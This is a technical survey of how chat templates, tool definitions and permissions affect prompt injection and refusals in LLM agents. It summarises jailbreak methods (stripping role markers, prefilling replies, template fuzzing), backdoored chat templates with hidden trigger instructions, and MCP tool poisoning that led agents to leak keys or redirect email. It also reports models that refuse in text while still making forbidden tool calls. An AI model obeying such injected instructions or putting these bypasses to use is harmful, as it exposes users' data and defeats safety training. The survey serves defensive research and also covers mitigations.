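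The experiment would measure whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. Let Δ be the gain in attack success from reserved ids in unedited runs, and Δ_fixed the gain when the role scores are fixed. If Δ is large and Δ_fixed is close to zero, reserved markers work by changing the role that the model assigns to the text. If the two are about equal, the markers affect the model's behaviour in some other way. The same comparison for style would show whether role confusion causes attacks to succeed or only accompanies them.

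Editing hidden states can also damage a model in unrelated ways, so the researchers would need to make equally large edits in random directions and check that the agent still carried out the user's real request. If style and markers acted through the same representation, protecting that representation could defend against both plain-language injections and forged markers. Otherwise, the mail agent would need a separate defence against each.

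## The template file and its effect on refusals

The chat template affects both which role a model obeys and whether it refuses harmful requests. Developers usually do safety training in the same fixed format as other instruction tuning, so the model learns to refuse in conversations that use that format. If someone changes or bypasses the template, the model may no longer refuse.

### Why refusals depend on the format

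*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions without that training. On harmful requests, safety training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of the reply far more than those of later tokens. Even a model without safety training is likely to continue safely if its reply begins with words like "I cannot", so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

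That opening comes straight after the template's last tokens, which end the user's message and start the assistant's. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested how much six models rely on those tokens. They gave each model a harmful request, then replaced the hidden states in one part of the input with hidden states from a harmless request of the same length. The effect of a replacement is

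effect = P(model complies | hidden states replaced) − P(model complies)

Replacing the hidden states of the template tokens increased compliance more than replacing those of the request. Although the template tokens are always the same, the models had apparently learned to combine evidence of harm in these tokens' hidden states and to refuse or comply based on it.

### Removing the markers or starting the reply

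*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to exploit this dependence, using 520 harmful instructions and eight models. In a format mismatch, the attacker removes the role markers or replaces them with another model's. In a message overflow, the attacker keeps the normal markers and writes the first words of the assistant's reply, such as "Sure, here is". The table gives the share of replies that a separate safety model judged harmful.

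| Model | Normal format | No markers | ChatML markers | Reply started by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | Not tested | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | Blocked by API | Blocked by API | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | Blocked by API | Blocked by API | 8.5% |
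| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | Blocked by API | Blocked by API | 24.2% |

Llama 3 almost never gave a harmful answer with ChatML markers, although its own format is different. Any recognisable conversation format may be enough to make some models refuse, but Vicuna was nearly as vulnerable with ChatML markers as with none. The rate for Claude 2.1 was low with the generic opening but rose to 83.1% when Jiang and colleagues tailored the opening to each request.

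Removing the markers can also make a model worse at other tasks. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on general knowledge questions by about 30% and often led to repetitive or meaningless text. The effect on refusals varies. Without a template, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to only 5.78% of requests.

Jiang and colleagues reduced harmful replies by fine-tuning Vicuna on examples of both attacks. After 20 passes through the data, the rate of harmful replies fell from 40.4% to zero for the attack without markers and from 89.4% to 1.9% for the attack with the generic opening. Vicuna's score on a test of conversational ability also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02, which is roughly the gap between the 70-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The test attacks were of the same kinds as those in training, so the result does not show that Vicuna would refuse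 harmful requests in an unfamiliar format.

### Searching for a template that stops refusals

Deleting a template is a crude attack, and TemplateFuzz, the search tool built by Shen and colleagues, makes smaller changes. It starts from a model's default template and works as follows:

1. Pick a promising template from those found so far, and one of its five elements to change.
2. Ask a language model to write a replacement for part of that element.
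3. Run the new template on 520 harmful questions and 1,140 general knowledge questions.
4. Favour templates that produce more harmful answers without lowering accuracy, and repeat.

The researchers ran 100 rounds on each of 12 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With the default template, 11 of the 12 answered fewer than 3% of the harmful questions. The best altered template for each model had an average attack success rate of 90.5%, 47.9 percentage points higher than the best *ChatBug* variant. When an attacker could try the five best templates on each question, the rate rose to 98.2%. Accuracy on the general knowledge questions fell by only 1.1% on average.

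To find out which elements mattered, the researchers let the tool change only one at a time on Llama 2 7B:

| Element changed | Success of the best template |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| System message | 28.8% |
| User and assistant messages | 60.4% |
| Role names | 27.3% |
| Delimiters between sections | 55.2% |
| Hint that starts the reply | 55.6% |
| All five | 95.6% |

The largest single effect came from the messages, but the tool can insert persuasive wording there, as in an ordinary jailbreak, so this result is weak evidence about formatting. The delimiters normally contain no request or argument, so their effect is better evidence that refusals depend on structure. A simple rule-based judge decided whether each answer was harmful. It agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time and wrongly counted 8.0% of refusals as successes, so small differences between the reported success rates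 are unreliable.

The researchers could not change the template on commercial services, so they pasted altered templates from open models in the same families into their prompts. On 100 questions, the best single template succeeded 40% of the time on Qwen-Plus, 55% on GPT-4 and 100% on DeepSeek-Reasoner. These attacks rely on forged markers inside a message, so a host can make the attacks harder by encoding message text separately from the template.

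Shen and colleagues suggest training models on many different templates so that refusals don't depend on one, but they did not test this.

### Role tags and turn boundaries

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the template one at a time. They studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They distilled three students on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with and without the chat template, and tested them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

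In the table, boundary tokens mark the start or end of a turn or of the whole text. Role tags identify the user's and assistant's turns. Each figure is an attack success rate.

| Model | Full template | No boundary tokens | No role tags | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled with template | 39.8% | 25.8% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
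| Gemma 2 2B, original | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, distilled with template | 19.6% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, distilled with template | 30.8% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

In all three original models, removing the role tags weakened refusals more than removing the boundary tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role tags also weakened refusals more than removing the whole template. A small mistake in a template could therefore make a model less safe than using no template would.

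Distillation with the full template made every student model less safe, even though the training data was harmless. Safety declined less without the template. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when it was distilled with the template, but only to 19.2% without it. Distillation with the template also reduced the separation between the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts.

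Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling without the template and then using the template in deployment. But their results show that some of the damage then appears when the model runs without the template, a format that developers are less likely to test. In that format, attack success on SORRY-Bench was 12.7 to 21.1 points higher for the students distilled without a template than for the original models. These students also gained less from distillation, with lower scores for instruction following. The models were small, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so full training might have a different effect.

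### Who is exposed

These attacks mostly require control over the text outside the user's message. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model has that control and can edit the template to get harmful answers. A company that serves an open-weight model gives its customers similar control if it accepts raw prompts, which are complete strings with the markers already in them. An operator can also weaken refusals by accident, for example by choosing the wrong template.

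A hosted API that accepts only a list of messages builds the prompt string itself, so *ChatBug*'s format mismatches were impossible on Gemini and Claude. GPT-3.5 was open to them because *ChatBug* tested it through a Microsoft service that accepted raw prompts. But any API that lets callers write the start of an assistant message is still open to the overflow attack.

### Templates with hidden instructions

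The operator may also be the victim if someone else has changed the chat template. Most templates are Jinja programs with conditions and loops, which the serving software runs on every request. Many people download open-weight models as GGUF files, which store the weights, tokenizer settings and template together. Model companies usually publish only full-size weights, so volunteers produce most of the compressed GGUF files that people run.

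Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied an attacker who downloads a GGUF file, replaces its template and uploads the result to a public site. This attacker can't change the weights, the training data or the victim's servers, and only needs someone to download the file and trust its template.

Let T be the original template, m a conversation, τ a trigger phrase and π a hidden instruction. The altered template T′ produces

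T′(m) = π as a system instruction, followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The change takes fewer than ten lines of ordinary Jinja. If the developer of the mail agent installed such a file with the trigger "newest email", the user's request for a summary would cause the template to add a system instruction to forward a file. The outsider would not need to send an email. A tokenizer that keeps reserved ids out of message text wouldn't help, because the template adds the hidden instruction with genuine system markers.

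The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with and without the altered template and with and without the trigger. In one test, the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and the trigger was "please answer precisely". Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, accuracy changed by only 1.7 points on average.

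The effect varied widely across models. When triggered, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B answered 19.2%, and Qwen3-4B answered 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way, but acknowledge they have shown only a correlation.

In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in about 90% of triggered replies when the address was visible and 81% when it was inside a hidden comment. They never included it without the trigger. Results were similar on four widely used inference engines.

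To test agents, the researchers used AgentDojo but put the attacker's goal in the template instead of a tool result. The attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered cases with gpt-oss-20b, 60.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, no model's rate exceeded 0.8%. In many of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before acting, and it seldom refused. Putting delimiters around tool results made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction never passes through a tool result.

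On a second agent benchmark, one defence that warned the Mistral model about injected instructions did reduce the success rate of attacks, from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also ran two demonstrations on unmodified agent software. A shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs and still completed the purchase. In five triggered runs, a coding agent produced a web application containing a script controlled by the attacker. The researchers chose these settings and triggers, so the runs show that the attack can work but not how often it would in practice.

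### What the scanners missed

The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, which scans models for malware and unsafe code. The completed scan they published, of a Phi-4 model, showed no warnings. The scanners look for programs that could harm the computer, but this template only adds text, as every template does. For the same reason, running templates in a sandbox doesn't help. Sandboxing fixed an earlier flaw in a popular library that let a malicious template run arbitrary code on the host.

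Hugging Face decided in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the study came out.

Fogel and colleagues removed their uploads after the scans, so the study does not estimate how many developers would have installed them. It also reports no malicious templates already in circulation. The attack takes little effort and is hard to notice, but how often it happens is unknown.

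### Using the template as a safeguard

An operator can use the same privileged position to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that delete role markers from the user's text, wrap the text in a block labelled as untrusted, and add a statement that the text can't override higher-level instructions. They tested one model from each of seven families on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 ordinary factual questions. The table shows their results averaged across the models.

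| Setup | Jailbreak prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Safety system prompt | 67% |
| Safety template | 69% |
| Both | 73% |

The researchers report a gain of 12.5 percentage points from using both. They also report no refusals of the ordinary questions, although their detailed results show that gpt-oss refused one of the 100. Factual questions are an easy test of needless refusal because few resemble a harmful request. The combination was not best for Llama 3.1, which refused 73% of the jailbreaks with the system prompt alone but only 63% with both. Yang and colleagues found that deleting role markers also causes problems when models have to copy or edit text that contains them.

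*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) also uses the template's tokens, to defend against attackers who write the start of a reply. The software pauses the model at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant message. The model then writes up to 20 tokens as a test. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the test tokens and lets the model continue the reply.

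Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue less than 25% of the time when its reply began with 100 harmful tokens. With the inserted tokens, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. A faster version applies a simple classifier to the hidden states at the inserted tokens. It stopped nearly all harmful replies across several open-weight model families and rarely stopped harmless ones.

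Leong and colleagues consider it a weakness that safety decisions are concentrated in these tokens, because an attack can prevent a refusal by disturbing a few positions. Zhang and colleagues show that this concentration also gives operators a convenient place to check a reply. Such checks help a company that controls how its model generates text, but someone running their own copy can leave them out.

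### Signing, pinning and reviewing templates

An operator can avoid most of the risk from altered templates by using the model company's original template instead of the one in the downloaded file. Some serving software, including llama-server, can load a template from a separate file. The operator can then pin the template by recording its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and refusing to start the model if the hash differs. Pinning also catches accidental edits, which keeps the model in the format that its safety tests covered.

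Fogel and colleagues released a tool for operators who want to keep the bundled template. It compares the templates in two GGUF files and shows every changed line, so one of the files must be a trusted original. Someone has to read the differences, because the tool also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own system prompt or a safety template like the ones above.

Reading the template's code is a better way to detect tampering than testing its output. An altered template gives exactly the same output as the original until the trigger appears (see the formula for T′), and a tester is unlikely to guess the trigger phrase. The code has to contain both the condition and the hidden instruction, though an attacker can disguise them.

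A model-sharing site could detect this pattern by automatically searching for templates that test the user's text for a specific phrase and then add system instructions. Fogel and colleagues say such a scanner would have caught the altered files in their evaluation. However, an attacker who expected the scan could encode the phrase or spread the logic across several parts of the template to avoid detection. Human review may also be practical, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. The site could review each template once and flag any file with an unfamiliar one.

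Digital signatures would let operators verify who made a file. A publisher signs it with a private key, and the operator's software checks the signature before loading it. GGUF files currently circulate without signatures or a record of how they were made. If the model company signed its files, operators could detect any later change to the template, but volunteers make most of the compressed files and would have to sign their own versions. Their signatures would identify the publisher but would not show that the template is safe, so an operator would still need to review it or compare it with the original.

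## Tool definitions, tool calls and tool results

An agent affects the outside world by writing text in a particular format, which the harness reads and acts on. The same format also adds the definitions of the available tools and the results they return to the model's input, and third parties often write both.

### One tool call, step by step

The Harmony guide from OpenAI follows a question about the weather in San Francisco through these steps:

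1. *Definition.* The developer describes a tool named "get_current_weather" in JSON. The renderer rewrites this in a style similar to the programming language TypeScript and puts it in the developer message. A comment explains what the tool does. The tool takes a location, which can be any text, and an optional temperature unit, either "celsius" or "fahrenheit".
2. *Choice.* After the user's question, the model writes in its analysis channel that it needs this tool.
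3. *Recipient.* The model starts a message on the commentary channel and names the tool as the recipient.
4. *Arguments.* It declares the data type as JSON and writes an object with "location" set to "San Francisco".
5. *Stop.* It produces the call marker, and the server stops generating.
6. *Execution.* The harness reads the recipient and arguments and runs the matching function.
7. *Result.* The harness adds a message with the tool's name in place of a role. The content is a JSON object reporting sun and a temperature of 20.
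8. *Next turn.* The harness opens a new assistant message and runs the model on the whole conversation, including its earlier reasoning. The model can then answer or call another tool.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the application always sets a message's role, but the model usually writes the recipient. An injected instruction can therefore influence which tool the model calls as well as what the call contains. In the mail example, the outsider's sentence might make the agent call the forwarding tool, or it might only change the address in a call the user requested.

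Even in OpenAI's own example, the call gives only a city, although the description in the tool definition specifies a city and state. A format check would accept the call because the schema only requires text.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and MCP represent tools

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to other people's tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and the harness is its client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, defines the messages they exchange.

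| Part | OpenAI's Harmony | Anthropic's API | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | TypeScript-like text in the developer message | Name, description and input schema, in a separate field of the request | Name, description and input schema, plus an optional output schema and annotations, in the server's tool list |
| Call | Assistant message with the tool as recipient | "Tool use" block in an assistant message | Request with the tool's name and arguments |
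| Result | Message headed by the tool's name | "Tool result" block in a user message | Response with a list of content items and an error flag |
| Who reads it | The model | Anthropic's servers, which render it for the model | The harness and the tool server |

The harness fetches the tool definitions, converts them to the model provider's format and passes them to the model, which never reads an MCP message directly. MCP standardises what a server sends, but not the role under which the model reads it. According to the July release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the tool's name now also appears in an HTTP header, so a gateway can authorise a call without reading its contents.

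An MCP result can contain text, images, audio or links. Each item can include annotations for its intended audience, priority and last modification time. Like the application's message list, however, the items have no standard field for recording where their content came from.

The specification also recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call. Attackers can exploit this too. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes an attack that replaces a tool's result with a fake error containing new instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get the real result. Across the benchmark's 12 types of attack, the average success rate of a malicious tool ranged from 2% to 88%, with a mean of 42.4%.

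### What a schema can check

A schema can limit which arguments a call contains, their types and their allowed values. For example, it can require a location, reject a number as the location's value and ban extra arguments. These checks catch many mistakes and some attacks, such as attempts to add an argument the tool doesn't have.

A tool's schema can't show whether anyone authorised a call. Suppose a forwarding tool takes a file name and an email address. If the user asks the agent to forward a file to an outside address, the model writes a JSON object containing the file name and that address. If an email from an outsider contains the same request and the model follows it, the model writes an identical object. The schema applies only to the object, so it has to accept both calls or reject both.

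A developer could list the permitted addresses in the schema, which would block the outsider but also any legitimate new recipient. As of the July 2026 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tool schemas can use any keyword in the current version of JSON Schema. Developers can now write more detailed rules, such as making the allowed values of one argument depend on another, but no keyword refers to who asked for the call.

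Schemas can also restrict results. Harmony gives every tool the return type "any", so its definitions don't restrict what a tool returns. In MCP, a server can declare an output schema, and clients should check results against it. A field that accepts only numbers cannot contain an injected sentence. But some results include free text, which can. The MCP specification's weather example has a free-text field for conditions, and a tool that returns emails needs at least one for the message.

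The specification also recommends that servers repeat structured results as plain text, for compatibility with older clients. A harness that checks the structured version and then gives the model the text could miss an instruction that appears only in the text.

### Schema-constrained decoding

OpenAI warns that including a schema in the prompt influences the model's output but doesn't guarantee that the output will match the schema. The model conditions on the schema as it does on other text, which makes matching tokens more likely. Other tokens keep some probability, so the model can still produce an invalid call.

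Schema-constrained decoding enforces the match in software. The server converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define the allowed strings. Before each token, it finds the set V of tokens that could still lead to an allowed string. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x, the server samples from

q(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summed over y in V, if x is in V

q(x) = 0 otherwise

In the weather example, when the model fills in the temperature unit, it can only write "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The probability of "kelvin" is zero, however likely it would otherwise be. The call always fits the schema unless the model reaches its length limit before completing it.

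This guarantees only the form of the call. The outsider's email is still in the model's context and can affect the probabilities, and the model can still output any address that fits the schema.

Constraining a model's output with a grammar that allows only tool calls can make the model less safe, because it can't write a refusal. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites earlier work in which forced function calls got harmful requests past older models' safety training more than 90% of the time. A grammar that also allows an ordinary reply avoids this problem.

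### The authority of a description

Harmony puts function definitions in the developer message. If a developer connects the mail agent to a third-party MCP server, the server's tool descriptions appear there as comments. Taken literally, OpenAI's chain of command then ranks those descriptions above the user, even though results from the same server have no authority.

A model can't simply ignore instructions in tool descriptions, because useful descriptions contain them. For example, OpenAI's definition of its browser tool includes rules for formatting citations and a ban on quoting more than ten words from a result. The format doesn't distinguish a rule about using the tool from a rule about something else, such as where a different tool should send email.

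Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this, and called the attack tool poisoning. Invariant Labs gave Cursor, a coding agent, a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read the user's configuration file and a private key for logging in to other computers, then pass them to the tool as a "side note". Cursor did so. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the key. The call was also valid under the tool's schema, which allowed any text in that argument.

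In a second demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server with the adding tool. This time, the adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Without the tool having to run, Cursor sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user named another recipient, and didn't mention the change.

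A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description and pinning it with a hash, much as an operator can pin a chat template.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model configurations on 1,348 poisoned tool descriptions, alongside the tools of 45 real MCP servers. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective type of attack, which changed an argument in a call the user had requested, worked 46.7% of the time. The highest refusal rate was less than 3%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

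Text in a tool description doesn't necessarily have more influence than text in a tool result. When Wang and colleagues moved injections from the InjecAgent benchmark into tool descriptions, Qwen3-8B followed at most 0.1% of them. With reasoning on, it followed 41.8% of the descriptions written for *MCPTox*. They suggest that an injection in a result benefits from being the latest text, whereas one in a description has to specify when to act and give a plausible reason. *MCP-ITP* (2026) presents a system that generates such descriptions automatically. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that this system succeeded 84.2% of the time.

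Shaikh and Montaruli's own study is the most recent, and its harness actually ran the tools. They tested 18 models against 45 attacks in 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework). They planted a secret file and monitored a server to which the attacks tried to send it. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed tests. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the models, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, the highest.

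In most of these successes, the harness sent out the call but no theft was confirmed. The secret reached the server in 255 cases, or 2.8% of completed tests. Many of the other calls went to dummy tools that couldn't send anything, so real tools would probably have leaked more. Results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks and the definition of success. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6% in this study but 70.9% in *MCPTox*.

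None of the 11 frameworks inspected the tool descriptions. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI (16.6%) because it rejects duplicate tool names, which some of the attacks used. The rate was 34.4% for smolagents, which presents tools as Python objects. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that this rate is higher because safety training on structured definitions doesn't carry over to code, but they did not isolate this cause.

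A scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns caught only 20 of the 45 attacks and rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

### Refusing in text and in tool calls

Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but in four of those it identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira had found a similar mismatch when users themselves made harmful requests. They gave six leading models mock tools containing sensitive records and counted how often a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final answer.

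When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the conversations it ended with a refusal, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final answer came after the tool calls, so a model may sometimes have decided to refuse only after it saw the data. In a real application, the harness might already have carried out the calls by then.

Claude avoided forbidden calls more often than the other models largely because it used tools less. With a neutral prompt, it avoided them in 80% of tests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tool in 74% of tests. When they did use tools, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

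*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared matched chat and tool requests on five open-weight models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced this rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The tool requests named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain some of the difference between chat and tool use.

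In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each harmful request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. In the middle column of the table, the model's input included the relevant tool definitions and an instruction to answer in ordinary prose.

| Model | Refusals in chat | Refusals with tools visible | Refusals when told to call a tool |
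|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

A system prompt about being an agent had little consistent effect without tools. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop across the eight models in the study, and instructing the model to call one accounted for the rest.

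The models still represented harm internally, since simple classifiers on their hidden states distinguished harmful from harmless requests both with tools and in chat. But at the same internal harm score, the models were less likely to refuse a request that came with tools. Refusals were also easier to break with tools. On requests that Qwen3-32B had refused in both settings, an automated search for disruptive text broke 92% of refusals with tools and 8% in chat.

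Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge refusals in chat but checked for actual calls in the tool setting, and this difference may account for part of the gap. They also turned reasoning off where they could. Cartagena and Teixeira tested models from February 2026 or earlier, and the two later studies tested open-weight models, so the size of the gap in the newest frontier models is unknown. A developer who has tested an agent's refusals only in chat therefore has little evidence about what it will do with tools.

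### MCP's tool annotations

MCP servers can attach annotations to a tool to describe its behaviour. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) list four yes-or-no hints, with cautious defaults for tools that don't provide them:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
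| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | It interacts with outside people or systems | True |

A harness can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. The mail-reading tool would be read-only but open-world, because strangers can write emails. After the agent calls it, the harness could treat the session as exposed to untrusted text and require approval before another tool sends anything out.

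The hints are useful only if they are true, and a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The current specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust, and according to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. The maintainers recommend enforcing important limits with network controls or sandboxes rather than annotations.

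An earlier overview from Model Context Protocol (2025) applies the same caution to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". This wording is broad enough to include the text that Invariant Labs exploited. But a harness can ignore an annotation and still use the tool, whereas the model usually needs the description to identify what the tool does. A later draft from Model Context Protocol says that the protocol can't enforce these principles.

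In the Model Context Protocol, hints currently apply to a whole tool, so a tool that reads email has the same hints whether it returns a colleague's email or an outsider's. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for annotations about trust and sensitivity. The protocol's working group on annotations is considering whether to allow annotations on individual results, which would let a server mark the two emails differently.

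## Agent permissions inside and outside the message format

Suppose the outsider's email has fooled the model, and the mail agent writes a call to forward the file. The file leaves only if the harness runs that call. Developers can protect the file with three things that people often confuse:

- A *role label* marks the email as tool output and asks the model to respect the authority levels it learned in training.
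- A *tool list* limits what the model can request. If it contains only the mail reader, there is no forwarding tool to call.
- An *enforced check* is code that decides whether a requested call runs. It might refuse to send files to anyone outside the user's contacts.

A role label works only if the model follows it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan contest in which all 13 frontier models sometimes obeyed injected instructions, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. A check in code gives the same result however persuasive the injected text is, but it can still be wrong if its rule is too loose or its information is false.

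| Control | Who sets it | Where it takes effect | What text in the model's input can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role label | Application and template | In the model | Persuade the model to ignore it |
| Tool list | Developer, for each request | In the model's input, and in the harness if it rejects unlisted tools | Misuse a listed tool, but not add one |
| Tool-choice setting | Developer, for each request | On the provider's server | Influence the arguments of any call the setting allows |
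| Human approval | Developer or user | In the harness, before the call runs | Make a harmful call look routine |
| Sandbox | Operator or user | In the operating system or virtual machine | Misuse whatever the sandbox permits |
| MCP authorisation | User and server owner | On the MCP server | Misuse permissions the user has already granted |

### Tool lists and tool choice

Most model APIs accept a new tool list with each request, so a developer can fit the list to the task. To summarize an email, for example, the harness could offer only the mail reader. But the model receives the list as text and can still write a call to a tool that isn't on it. The list restricts which tools run only if the harness rejects every unlisted call, including calls to tools it would run for another request. The harness also has to finalize the list before the model reads anything untrusted, or the email could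 influence which tools are included.

Dividing tools among several agents shortens each agent's tool list. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) did this with the AgentDojo benchmark in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. In the office tasks, a coordinating agent sat above three others, one with nine email tools, one with seven calendar tools and one with eight file tools. Five models completed an average of 71.7% of ordinary tasks with the tools divided and 71.0% with them undivided. Injections still succeeded 12.9% of the time in the divided version.

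A tool-choice setting controls whether the model calls a tool. The developer can leave the decision to the model, forbid calls, require a call, or require a particular tool. If the developer forbids calls once the agent has fetched the email, the agent can only write the summary. Requiring a call can be dangerous because the model may be unable to refuse.

Neither control helps much when the user's task needs the forwarding tool, because the tool then has to be on the list and the outsider can try to change the address.

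### Human approval

The harness can also require the user's approval before it runs a call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without approval but requires it for others. An injected instruction can't remove this check, but the user has to notice that a call is harmful. In Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, the approval dialog didn't show the key that the agent was about to send.

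Users who see many permission prompts stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands they approved were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic study described by Hightower (2026), in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic classifier caught 89%. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the classifier by default.

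By those figures, the classifier misses about one in nine dangerous commands. It must also interpret what the user wanted, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommends also running the agent in an isolated environment.

In Kolluri and colleagues' approach, the agent tracks which data is untrusted and asks the user for approval only when a call would break a policy. On AgentDojo, a basic version of this reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This saves effort, but if the user overlooks an eleventh item injected by an attacker, endorsing the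 email approves that item too.

### Sandboxes and MCP authorisation

A sandbox runs an agent's commands in an isolated environment, with access only to chosen files and network addresses. Text in an email the agent reads can't widen those limits. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox doesn't check how the agent uses the access it has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message.

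MCP authorisation controls which clients may use a tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process for servers reached over the web:

1. The harness contacts the server without credentials. The server refuses and indicates how to obtain them.
2. The user approves access through an authorisation server. The permissions are called scopes, and one might cover reading files but not changing them.
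3. The authorisation server issues an access token for that particular MCP server.
4. The MCP server checks the token with each request and refuses calls that need a scope the token lacks.

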